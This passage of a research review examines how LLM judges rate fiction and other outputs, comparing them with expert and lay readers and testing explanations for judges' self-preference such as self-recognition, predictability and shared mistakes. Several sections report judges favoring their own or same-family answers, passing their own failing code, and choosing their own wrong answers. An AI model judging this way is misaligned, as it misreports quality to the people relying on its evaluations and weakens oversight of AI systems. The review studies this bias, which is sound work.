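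*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, compared with the 73% implied by the odds ratio. The two figures would agree if the higher one counts majority votes. If three readers each independently choose the human passage 73.5% of the time, the majority chooses it 82.7% of the time.

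General readers' agreement with one another about quality was 0.08, barely above chance, while the trained writers reached 0.41. The 57% is therefore a slight overall preference among readers with very different opinions, and it would be a stretch to call it a lay standard of good prose.

The trained writers were also competitors, which weakens them as judges, and they may have favored the kind of prose their programs teach. They were also writing in someone else's voice, which isn't their usual work. Even so, the result limits how far quality can explain model judges' preference for machine stories. Most of the machine stories those judges have favored came from ordinary prompting, and general readers only mildly approved of prompted prose, while trained readers clearly disapproved of it.

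### What fine-tuning changed

After the models were fine-tuned, trained writers chose the machine passage for quality 58% of the time (confidence interval about 52% to 63%). They had rejected the passages from prompted chatbots, so something in the chatbots' usual prose must have put them off, and fine-tuning either removed it or made up for it. With both groups of readers combined, fine-tuning changed the rate of choosing the machine passage for quality by between −14 and +46 percentage points, depending on the author.

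Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning removes stylistic quirks such as clichés. As evidence, they report that Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. When trained writers compared prompted passages with human-written ones, they were much less likely to choose passages with high detection scores.

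That last finding adds almost nothing to the main result. Pangram flagged nearly every prompted passage and no human ones, so its score indicates little more than whether a human or a model wrote the text. The published odds ratios for a one-unit increase in the score are about 0.13 for quality and 0.16 for style, the same as those for authorship.

Measured features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection score and trained writers' choices before fine-tuning, and only 1.3% afterward. Clichés therefore explain part of the writers' dislike, but about five-sixths of it has some other source. In their written reasons, they discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Training on an author's complete works could change all of these at once.

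The experts may also have recognized machine writing and marked it down for that reason, as may have happened with the five-sentence stories. Fine-tuning would remove this effect too. To help separate dislike of the prose from dislike of machine authorship, researchers could ask these readers to guess who wrote each passage, then look at the cases where they guessed wrong.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred machine passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell excellent machine writing from human writing, and some began to question their own criteria.

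The fine-tuned passages would make a good test for a model judge. A judge that shares trained writers' taste should prefer them to the prompted passages, while one that rewards chatbot style should prefer the prompted passages. The reader study used AI detectors rather than model judges, so it didn't test this.

### How model judges did on expert-labeled pairs

Model judges have, however, evaluated some closely related passages. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five collections into the Writing Quality Benchmark, a set of 4,729 pairs of texts, each labeled to show which text is better. One collection pairs passages by award-winning authors with imitations by 28 graduate writing students, apparently the same students as in the reader study.

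The table shows how often four judges chose the text labeled as better. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Pairs | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* paragraphs and machine imitations | 7.5% | 31.5% | 25.8% | 67.7% |
| Stories from *Art or Artifice?* | 56.2% | 54.9% | 67.4% | 85.4% |
| Machine drafts and edited versions | 37.8% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 41.4% |
| Famous authors and student imitations | 47.7% | 47.3% | 68.7% | 67.5% |
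| Pairs of chatbot answers, ranked by the public | 55.4% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 59.6% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each imitated 280 paragraphs from *The New Yorker*, working from a summary of the content and style. When GPT-4o judged the imitations against the originals, it chose the human paragraph only 7.5% of the time (first row). Self-preference can't explain the whole result, because only half of the imitations were GPT-4o's own. Even if it chose its own every time, it must have chosen Claude's 85% of the time.

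But no reader compared these paragraphs. The researchers assumed that the published author's version was better, and they made the same assumption about the student imitations. Trained writers' choices in the reader study suggest that this assumption is usually but not always right. It also lets a program get a perfect score in the first row without measuring quality. Pangram, the AI detector, did so by picking whichever paragraph looked less machine-made.

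The edited drafts are better evidence because three professional writers ranked them. Each machine-written passage appeared in three versions, including one edited by a professional. In one example, the editor's changes included cutting a phrase about the rain "drumming out a rhythm" like the narrator's heartbeat, and the passage's quality score rose from 3.3 to 7.0 out of 10.

Each of the four judges agreed with the writers' rankings only 38 to 41% of the time. Agreement below 50% means the judges consistently preferred what the professionals disliked.

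Giving GPT-4o five labeled examples raised its score from 7.5% to 39.5% on the *New Yorker* paragraphs, but only from 37.8% to 40.3% on the edited drafts. It apparently learned to choose human authors more often, but not to recognize what the professionals valued.

The newest of the four, o3, did better with human stories. Each group in *Art or Artifice?* has one human story and three machine stories, so half of the pairs compare a human story with a machine story (the paper says a quarter). To reach 85.4% overall, o3 must have judged at least 71% of those pairs correctly. The experts strongly favored the human stories, so o3 probably did too, though it may have recognized some of them from *The New Yorker*. It was still no better than the others at judging edits.

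A model can learn something closer to expert taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of machine drafts and professional edits, and it reached 72.6% on the edited drafts. Nine professional writers also ranked new texts that the model had scored. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

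The researchers then had a version of this model score imitations that the students and chatbots had written from the same detailed instructions. The students' median score was 8.6 out of 10, and the best chatbots' medians were around 7. This matches the trained readers' preference but doesn't independently confirm it, because the researchers had first trained the model to give human writing high scores. They used 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all labeled 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, all labeled 7.5.

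### Why expert and lay readers disagree

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, propose that experts and lay readers value different things. They combined five earlier datasets, which together covered 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story. These included sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how closely neighboring sentences are related, and how much the emotional tone changes.

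For each reader, the researchers took pairs of stories that the reader had scored differently and calculated the difference in every feature. They then trained a separate random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict which story the reader preferred. They grouped readers by how much each forest relied on each feature and found two types. The preferences of the first type, mostly lay readers, depended on readability and richness of language. Those of the second, mostly experts, depended more on the development of themes, variety of expression and changes in feeling.

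The study's profiles can show which features separate a reader's favorites from the rest, but not whether the reader wants more or less of them. If one reader loves long sentences and another hates them, sentence length will matter equally in both forests, and the two readers will look alike.

A larger problem is that experts and lay readers read different stories. Business students rated short film synopses, for example, while critics rated stories from *The New Yorker* and their machine counterparts. Some of the difference between the two groups' ratings could therefore come from the texts. The same applies to the conflicting results that Marco and colleagues set out to explain. Lay readers rated a small, older language model above average human writers, and critics rated the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4, but Pron was much stronger competition than the average writers.

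In the experiment with 50 authors' styles, lay readers and experts read the same kind of passages, and the written reasons for their choices support the proposed split. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that lay readers praised flow, organization and clarity, and often called their choice "easier to follow". Experts wrote more about voice and technique.

Model judges can give reasons similar to those of the lay readers, though the single example here is weak evidence of a pattern. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, a model preferred a machine-written paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, calling it more streamlined and praising its flow and emotional depth.

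### Lay readers and machine writing since 2024

In 2024, Porter and Machery reported the best-known case of lay readers preferring machine writing. They had people without expertise in poetry compare work by famous poets with GPT-3.5's imitations. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* recounts that these readers identified the author correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and rated the imitations higher for beauty and rhythm. Porter and Machery suggest that the machine poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, one participant complained that T. S. Eliot's lines made no sense.

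*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) found much the same in Czech, a language that makes up a tiny share of models' training data. The researchers cut 16 poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza. They showed 126 people a mixture of these stanzas and the poets' own, but never both versions for the same poem. Participants correctly guessed whether a poet or the model had written a stanza 45.8% of the time, and on average they rated the machine stanzas at least as highly as the poets'. Familiarity with poetry didn't help them guess correctly.

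Participants also gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed a machine had written. The researchers call this an authorship bias, but participants guessed the author and rated the stanza at the same time, so disliking a stanza might have led them to guess that a machine wrote it.

A study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University avoids this problem by assigning the labels. It involved 1,682 people and six short stories, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). *Bot or not*, apparently an earlier version, describes an experiment in which 1,498 adults each read a story by a person or by ChatGPT. The researchers told half of them that a human had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers found the machine story better and more absorbing, but they gave higher ratings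 on both measures when told that a human had written what they read.

In other parts of the study, participants read two stories on the same theme and tried to pick the human one. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that they were right between 40% and 52% of the time. Experience with AI systems improved their guesses, but familiarity with fiction did not.

Six stories can't represent machine fiction in general, no matter how many people read them. Smaller tests have the same limitation. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) had 20 people read two ChatGPT-4o stories and one by Alberto Moravia, and the machine stories came out slightly ahead. In an informal test by the fantasy novelist Lawrence (2025), readers gave machine-written stories higher average scores than stories by published authors. One of those authors took the test and put two machine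 stories at the top.

Together, these results are good evidence that some human readers share model judges' preference for machine text, but weaker evidence that the same qualities in the stories explain both preferences.

### High scores for literary nonsense

In 2026 Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, rate text that sounds literary but means almost nothing. Heilig asked them to score short texts out of 10 for literary quality, according to the news agency AFP's report in The Star, *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, then made the text stranger by adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon.

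The most extreme versions were close to gibberish. The models rated one highly even though it began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". They consistently scored such nonsense above plainer text, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also change how the models evaluated it, for better or worse.

These scores can't reflect a good plot or a convincing character, because the text has neither. The models must have been responding to something on the surface, probably the unusual, literary-sounding words. But the starting text was deliberately flat, so almost any ornament might improve it. A harder test would compare the nonsense with good prose. Nonsense can also be a respectable genre. The Czech experiment, for example, included work by T. R. Field, who wrote a poem almost entirely in invented words.

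Heilig noticed that GPT began labeling some of the test phrases a "literary experiment" after an earlier version of the experiment appeared in August 2025. Heilig suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the model to recognize them, but the published phrases could also have entered its training data. Either way, good results on those phrases would no longer show that the underlying weakness was gone.

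Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved in the research, said that nonsense like Heilig's phrases could disrupt a model's judgment, but he doubted that people are very different. Readers sometimes admire what they don't understand, especially if they believe it is important. But readers in Porter and Machery's experiment seem to have given lower ratings to poems they couldn't follow. Asking people to rate Heilig's phrases blind would show whether they share the models' weakness.

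### Whose taste the judges share

Many model judges agree with lay readers rather than experts about ordinary chatbot prose. The Writing Quality Benchmark found a similar pattern. The four judges agreed with the public's choices 55 to 60% of the time, but with professional writers' rankings of edits only about 40% of the time. However, 55 to 60% is only slightly above chance, and the public and the professionals ranked different texts.

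Training may explain the resemblance. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, point out that developers commonly train chatbots to produce answers that ordinary users would rate highly, which rewards mass appeal. Their argument concerns models as writers, but the same training could also shape a model's verdicts as a judge.

But judges don't consistently rate fiction as lay readers do. The GPT models' scores for nonsense are one example, and another comes from *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026). When DeepSeek-R1 scored 30 texts ranging from Toni Morrison to anonymous forum posts, it rated the literary passages highest. Moëll then damaged five famous passages in different ways. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores by about 0.4 points out of 10, while making the voice generic lowered them by 2.3 and simplifying the structure by 2.8. Experts mention voice, at least, more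 than lay readers do.

However, R1 recognized four of the five literary passages, so their reputation may have raised the scores. In the Writing Quality Benchmark, which paired less familiar *New Yorker* paragraphs with fluent machine imitations, R1 chose the imitations about 68% of the time. That comparison is harder than telling a Virginia Woolf passage from a damaged copy of it.

People can enjoy a story without thinking it has much artistic value, so lay readers' agreement with the model judges wouldn't settle whether the machine stories are better. Klinge and colleagues took ten winning stories from a flash fiction competition, had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each, and showed readers the pairs without saying who wrote which. Readers generally enjoyed the GPT-4o stories more. But readers who defined kitsch as emotionally charged or sentimental writing picked the machine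 story as the kitschier one in 85% of their choices, compared with only 32% for those who defined it simply as bad art.

Some readers evidently want sentiment and an easy read, and a story that provides both succeeds for them. But even by their standard, better writing doesn't fully explain the model judges' scores, because the judges favored the machine-written five-sentence stories more strongly than lay readers did.

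## Do judges favor text they find easy to predict?

Since the quality of machine stories doesn't fully explain why judges prefer them, researchers have looked for causes in the judges themselves. In 2024, one group suggested that a judge recognizes its own writing, and another that it favors any text it can easily predict. Neither group studied fiction, and the larger experiments that followed didn't either. A few recent experiments have measured both how predictable stories are and which ones judges choose.

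### Recognizing its own summaries

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarize news articles. Each model then saw one of its own summaries beside a summary of the same article by a person or another model. In separate requests, the researchers asked the model which summary it preferred and which it had written. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no preference on the first question and no recognition on the second.

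On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, GPT-4 scored 0.75 for recognizing its own summaries and 0.91 for preferring them. Human readers had a milder preference for GPT-4's summaries, choosing them over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. The comparison is rough because GPT-4's scores also cover pairings with human-written summaries, which the readers didn't judge.

To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries. They also trained separate copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary. The table gives the results for copies trained and tested on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

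| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition | Preference for its own |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary (10 examples) | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Its own summary (500 articles) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| The longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

After training on 500 articles, the model went from a slight preference against its own summaries to a near-total preference for them, although the training included nothing about quality. Self-recognition and self-preference also rose and fell together in the copies trained on other tasks. Panickssery and colleagues take this as a sign that the link isn't a side effect of one kind of training.

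Recognition and preference may also have matched because the trained copies no longer distinguished the recognition question from the preference question. The training and test questions had almost the same wording, and the answer was always "1" or "2", so a copy that had learned to pick the longer summary, or its own, may have kept doing so whatever the question was. A preference test in another format, such as a score out of five, would help rule this out. Llama 2's results were also less regular. After the same kind of training on another set of articles, its recognition score on that set was 0.45, slightly lower than before, although the paper's text reports over 90% accuracy for both models.

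The researchers also told the models who had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.94 with true labels and 0.89 when the labels credited them to someone else. Unless GPT-4 ignored the labels, it favored these summaries for some quality besides their supposed authorship. On the other set of articles, however, swapping the labels reversed its preference, from 0.73 to 0.32.

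Recognition is also harder when a judge reads one text at a time, as Tutone and colleagues' Llama judge did. When GPT-4 read single summaries, it gave an average probability of 0.04 that it had written its own and 0.20 that it had written Llama 2's. Panickssery and colleagues mention only one result on fiction, a 2023 experiment with pairs of ten-sentence fables in which GPT-4 identified its own less than half the time and GPT-3.5 did better.

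### Perplexity and chatbot answers

Under Wataoka and colleagues' perplexity explanation, a judge that favors predictable text can favor its own output without recognizing it.

They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. To measure self-preference, they compared how often a judge agreed with users who had preferred its own answer and with users who had preferred the other model's:

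$$\text{bias} = P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{user chose judge's answer}) - P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{user chose other answer})$$

Users preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 (94.5%). They preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 (42.5%). This difference of 52.0 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

GPT-4's preference for its own answers looks much smaller in a simpler comparison. It chose its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (89.9%), while users chose that answer in 87.6%, a difference of 2.3 percentage points.

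The bias score is so much larger partly because GPT-4 usually wrote the better answer and users sometimes vote carelessly. If GPT-4's answer were better in 900 of 1,000 pairs and users picked the worse answer 10% of the time, they would vote for GPT-4 in 820 pairs (810 correctly) and against it in 180 (90 correctly). A judge that always identified the better answer would agree with 98.8% of the votes for GPT-4 and 50% of the votes against it, for a bias score of 0.49 despite having no bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by comparing a judge's scores with separate reference judgments.

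The perplexity results don't depend on this score. For six open models, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity, then compared the judge's choices with users' choices in each group. Nearly all the judges tended to choose the more predictable answer. In four of the six, including both versions of Vicuna, this tendency was clearly stronger than in users. Llama 2 and later Llama models showed the same pattern.

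They also checked whether a judge treated its own answers differently from other models' answers when the perplexity difference was the same. For four of the six judges, authorship made little difference. This is the study's best evidence that self-preference is actually a preference for predictable text, because a judge that favored its own answers for being its own should have done so even at equal perplexity.

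But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score. They also didn't rewrite any answers to make them more or less predictable. A predictable answer may also differ from its rival in tone, format or confidence, and a judge could be responding to any of these.

### Four model families judge one another

Same-family preference is another way to test the idea, since related models should find each other's text easy to predict. In September 2026, Awuni and colleagues tested for this preference with Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A model from each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers to each prompt in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own output, but each saw answers by another model from its own family.

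An answer scored 1 if the judge chose it in both orders, 0 if the judge rejected it in both, and 0.5 if its choice changed with the order. A judge's support for a family is the average score of that family's answers. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1, so a judge's support for the four families always averages 0.5.

Yi's and Qwen's judges each rated their own family's answers 0.076 higher than the other judges did. Yi's judge gave Yi 0.497, while the other three judges gave it 0.421. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 0.620, while the other judges gave it 0.544. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others can hide or exaggerate this favoritism, because the families' answers differ in quality. Yi's judge looks unbiased by that comparison because Yi's answers were weak, which brought its score close to the 0.501 average that the judge gave the other families.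 Qwen's judge gave the other families 0.460 and looks strongly biased, partly because Qwen's answers were good.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Support from other judges | Naive difference | Same-family lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
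| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

(Llama's lift differs slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

The researchers write judge *j*'s support for family *c* as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where *b* is the family's general strength and *γ* is any extra support from that particular judge. Yi's average over all four judges is 0.440, so its strength is −0.060, and its own judge gives it 0.057 more than that average. Qwen's strength is +0.063, and its judge also adds 0.057. The naive difference equals 4/3 of strength and extra support combined, which comes to −0.004 for Yi and 0.160 for Qwen. The same-family lift is 4/3 of the extra support alone, so strength drops out. (The 4/3 appears because both methods compare one family or judge with the other three, not with the average of all four.)

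Part of the lift comes from the other families' judges. Families compete for the same points, so when Qwen's judge favors Qwen, support for Yi falls. Yi's lift is 0.076, of which 0.057 comes from its own judge's extra support and 0.019 from the other judges' lower support.

All four lifts are positive and statistically significant, and the overall same-family effect is 6.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Its size depends on which judges are on the panel, and removing Qwen's judge cuts it to 3.7 points. Quality differences don't seem to explain the effect. Two researchers compared 400 pairs of answers blind and agreed on 266. When Awuni and colleagues added those verdicts to their analysis of the matching pairs, the effect hardly changed.

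The lift might be larger if the judges were more consistent. They reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the order changed, and those cases count as ties. Among consistent choices, the lift was 21.1 points. But many more of those choices came from Qwen's judge than from Gemma's, so the researchers don't treat 21.1 points as a corrected estimate.

### How much predictability accounts for

The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from unrelated models. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so a typical token in an answer from the same family had about twice the probability of one in an unrelated model's answer.

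Awuni and colleagues then used regression to predict the judges' choices. After adjusting for the families' strength, style and answer length, the coefficient for an answer coming from the judge's own model family was 0.299 in log-odds, which would turn an even choice into a 57% chance of choosing that answer. When they added each answer's predictability, the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, which corresponds to a chance of about 53%. The remaining effect is still statistically significant.

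The researchers warn against concluding that predictability causes 61% of same-family preference. Related models often learn from similar data and go through similar training, so they may come to predict similar answers and also favor the same qualities in an answer. Predictability would then be a precise measure of how closely judge and author are related, and adding it to the analysis would shrink the family coefficient even if it had no effect on the judge.

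Another problem is that adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients even when the new variable is unrelated to the others. Suppose belonging to the same family adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of winning on every prompt. On half the prompts, the chance of winning rises from 50% to 73%, and on the other half from 88% to 95%. The average chance rises from 69% to 84%, so a regression that leaves out the type of prompt gives a coefficient of only 0.87. Adding the type of prompt would raise the coefficient to 1, although family and prompt type are unrelated. The percentage change in a coefficient after adding a variable therefore doesn't measure how much of the effect that variable explains.

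The predictability figures also cover only the first 400 characters of each answer, while the judge read all of it. The effect of predictability was modest, with an advantage of one standard deviation changing a 50% chance of being chosen by about 3.6 percentage points. The researchers say a stronger test would vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

### Judges that passed their own faulty code

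*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, April 2026) found self-preference that predictability doesn't seem to explain. The researchers had twelve models check answers against lists of yes-or-no requirements. They counted how often each judge marked a failed requirement as met, then divided the judge's error rate for its own answers by its rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A program determined the correct verdicts for code and simple instructions, and a majority vote of five models served as the reference for medical advice.

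For nine open models, the researchers also sorted all the answers by how predictable they were to the judge. Separately, they asked each judge whether it had written each answer.

| Ratio for the judge's own answers | Code | Medical advice | Simple instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most predictable quarter of answers | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Answers the judge recognized | 1.88 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Answers the judge did not recognize | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.09 |

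If judges favor their own answers only because those answers are predictable, the ratio should fall to 1 when the competing answers are equally predictable. On code it was still 1.48, although the confidence interval is wide (1.10 to 2.61). On medical advice it was close to 1, and on simple instructions it was slightly below 1, as Wataoka and colleagues would expect.

Even the result for code is questionable, because the bands of predictability were wide, each holding a quarter of all answers. Each judge wrote only one-twelfth of the answers, and few of those fell outside the most predictable quarter. A judge's own answers could therefore also have been the most predictable ones within that quarter. Narrower bands would give a fairer comparison.

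Recognition made the most difference on code, where the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge recognized and 0.72 for those it didn't. Pombal and colleagues see this as evidence that recognition matters. But a judge may be more willing to claim code as its own if it believes the code works, and that same belief would lead it to pass code that fails. Checking whether judges are also lenient toward other models' code that they wrongly claim would help separate these explanations. The ratio on code also rose with length, from 0.90 for the judges' shortest answers to 5.32 for their longest.

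### When judge and author make the same mistakes

Judges can also favor a model because it thinks as they do. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong. They measured how similar the judge and the author were on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, with the formula

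$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Observed agreement is the chance that both models choose the same option. Expected agreement is what their accuracy alone would produce. For example, if two models are each right half the time on questions with ten options, and their answers are independent, they will both be right 25% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 3% of the time. Their expected agreement is therefore 28%. If they actually agree 64% of the time, their similarity is (0.64 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.5.

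Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Good models resemble each other partly because they are right more often, and controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. However, the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, with 51% correct compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

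The judges had no answer key, so a judge that shares an author's mistake will mark it as correct. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognize the author or prefer predictable text. But the judge would probably also find the shared mistake easy to predict, so the four-family panel could show a link between likelihood and favoritism even if predictability doesn't cause the favoritism. Stories have no correct answers, but a judge and an author may share a standard for them, such as that a story should end with a reconciliation.

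Perplexity also leaves much of a judge's preference unexplained when researchers measure it directly. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge compared answers in English and Chinese, and its preferences correlated at only −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity. A linear relationship that strong accounts for at most about a sixth of the variation. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was in English.

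Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, suggest predictability as a cause of favoritism in image captioning but don't test it. Twelve models scored one another's captions, and with scores adjusted for each judge's leniency and each captioning model's strength, all twelve favored their own. LLaVA-1.5 also favored two later LLaVA models, which inherited some of its training data or components. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, strongly favored each other.

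### Predictable and unpredictable stories

All these measurements come from summaries, chatbot answers, code, medical advice, exam questions and captions. The prompts in the four-family panel cover 12 task categories, but Awuni and colleagues use the categories only as a control and don't report the lift for each one. They report a lift of 3.9 points for prompts from WildBench, a collection of real users' requests, and 7.7 points for the two other sources combined, but neither figure is for creative writing alone.

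Favoritism isn't necessarily worse in fiction just because taste is subjective. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5's ratio was about 20 on code, where a program checked every verdict, and only 1.5 on medical advice. Both Llama judges were harder on their own medical advice than on other models'. However, within the medical advice, the judges' self-preference was stronger on some themes, including communication.

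Fiction therefore needs its own tests. Tutone and colleagues found that less predictable stories got lower scores, but the pattern nearly disappeared among the machine-written stories. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used a more direct method, with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The earliest copy, or base model, was trained only to predict text. Later copies were trained to imitate example answers, and then to write answers that raters prefer.

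Seven of these copies wrote a total of 1,389 very short stories, on prompts such as the last phone call ever made. Each copy then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Because the base models can't reliably follow instructions, the researchers inferred each judge's preference from the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B".

Training made the stories more predictable. Measured with the OLMo-2 base model, stories by Zephyr's base model had a perplexity of about 8.2, while those written after the imitation stage had a perplexity of about 4.9. If training also made judges prefer predictable stories, the later copies should have favored them more than the base models did.

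With length held constant, the OLMo-2 base model favored the more predictable story in an average pair by about 2.3 percentage points, and the final version favored it by about 2.8. Zephyr leaned toward the less predictable story at every stage. Only the OLMo-2 base model's preference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Training may have had a larger effect than these figures suggest, but probably no more than 2.7 points on an average pair. These effects are small, but so was the effect of predictability on the judges in the four-family panel.

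The judges were also weak at evaluating stories. When asked which story was "more creative", one Zephyr copy chose a scrambled version over the original 87% of the time. The figures above come from asking which story was better, because all the judges passed the scrambling check on that question. Passing it takes little skill, though, and a large commercial model might respond differently to predictable prose.

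Larger judges chose less predictable stories in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). The study paired stories by reasoning models, which work through a task before answering, with stories by models that don't. The reasoning model's story had the higher perplexity in all 60 pairs, as measured with Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges. For example, GPT-5's stories had an average perplexity of 16.3, while those by DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, averaged 5.1. The panel of judges still preferred the reasoning models' stories, so the researchers argue that familiarity can't explain its choices.

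That rules out predictability as the main reason for this preference, but it could still have a weaker influence. If the reasoning models' stories were much better, a judge could choose them despite a mild preference for predictable prose. Comparing the judges with human readers of the same pairs would show whether the judges favored those stories less than they should have. The GPT models' high scores for Heilig's literary nonsense also suggest that predictability isn't the main influence, because such text must be hard to predict.

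Unpredictability isn't a reliable sign of quality either. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compares human-written and model-written continuations of texts. Quality peaked at a moderate level of uncertainty, which was higher for human writing than for machine writing. But in the *New Yorker* material, the correlation between uncertainty and quality was only about 0.02 for human continuations and 0.05 for machine ones. Consistently rewarding either predictable or surprising prose would therefore be a poor way to judge quality.

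Chae and colleagues offer their lists of story requirements as further evidence against the perplexity explanation. Each model had its own habits when choosing items, so its own lists should have been the most familiar to it. Yet when the lists carried no labels, the models showed no significant self-preference after the researchers adjusted for list quality and judge severity. But familiar choices don't necessarily make text more predictable, because a judge may find a ready-made sentence equally easy to predict whichever model picked it.

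Nik Khah and Bahreini couldn't fully isolate predictability either, because each of their pairs compared stories from two different stages of training. In a follow-up, they tried to vary how predictable the stories were while keeping the training stage the same. When Zephyr wrote the stories, the methods that made them less predictable also made some incoherent, leaving too few good ones for a fair comparison. Human editors might avoid this problem by replacing the stock phrases in a finished story with less common ones that readers like just as much.

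## Separating bias from quality, and correcting for it

Experiments on predictability may explain why a judge prefers a text, but they don't show whether the preference is a mistake. Showing that requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge.

### When an answer key settles the matter

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and short programming exercises, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma lines each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair presented in both orders.

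Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges, and they also chose their own answers more often, usually correctly. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a model has the correct answer in 950 of 1,000 such pairs. It chooses its own answer in 98% of those 950 pairs and in 86% of the other 50. That makes 931 correct choices of its own answer and 43 incorrect ones, so 96% of those choices are correct, even though the model rarely picks the other answer when its own is wrong.

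Chen and colleagues define harmful self-preference as a judge choosing its own wrong answer. But a model that has miscalculated a sum will probably accept the same wrong result from any source, so the 86% figure reflects ordinary error as well as favoritism.

### Lenient toward itself or toward every bad answer

To separate favoritism from error, researchers need to know how a judge treats other models' mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), took questions that a judge had answered badly and measured how often it voted for its own answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's bad answer and measured again, counting only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

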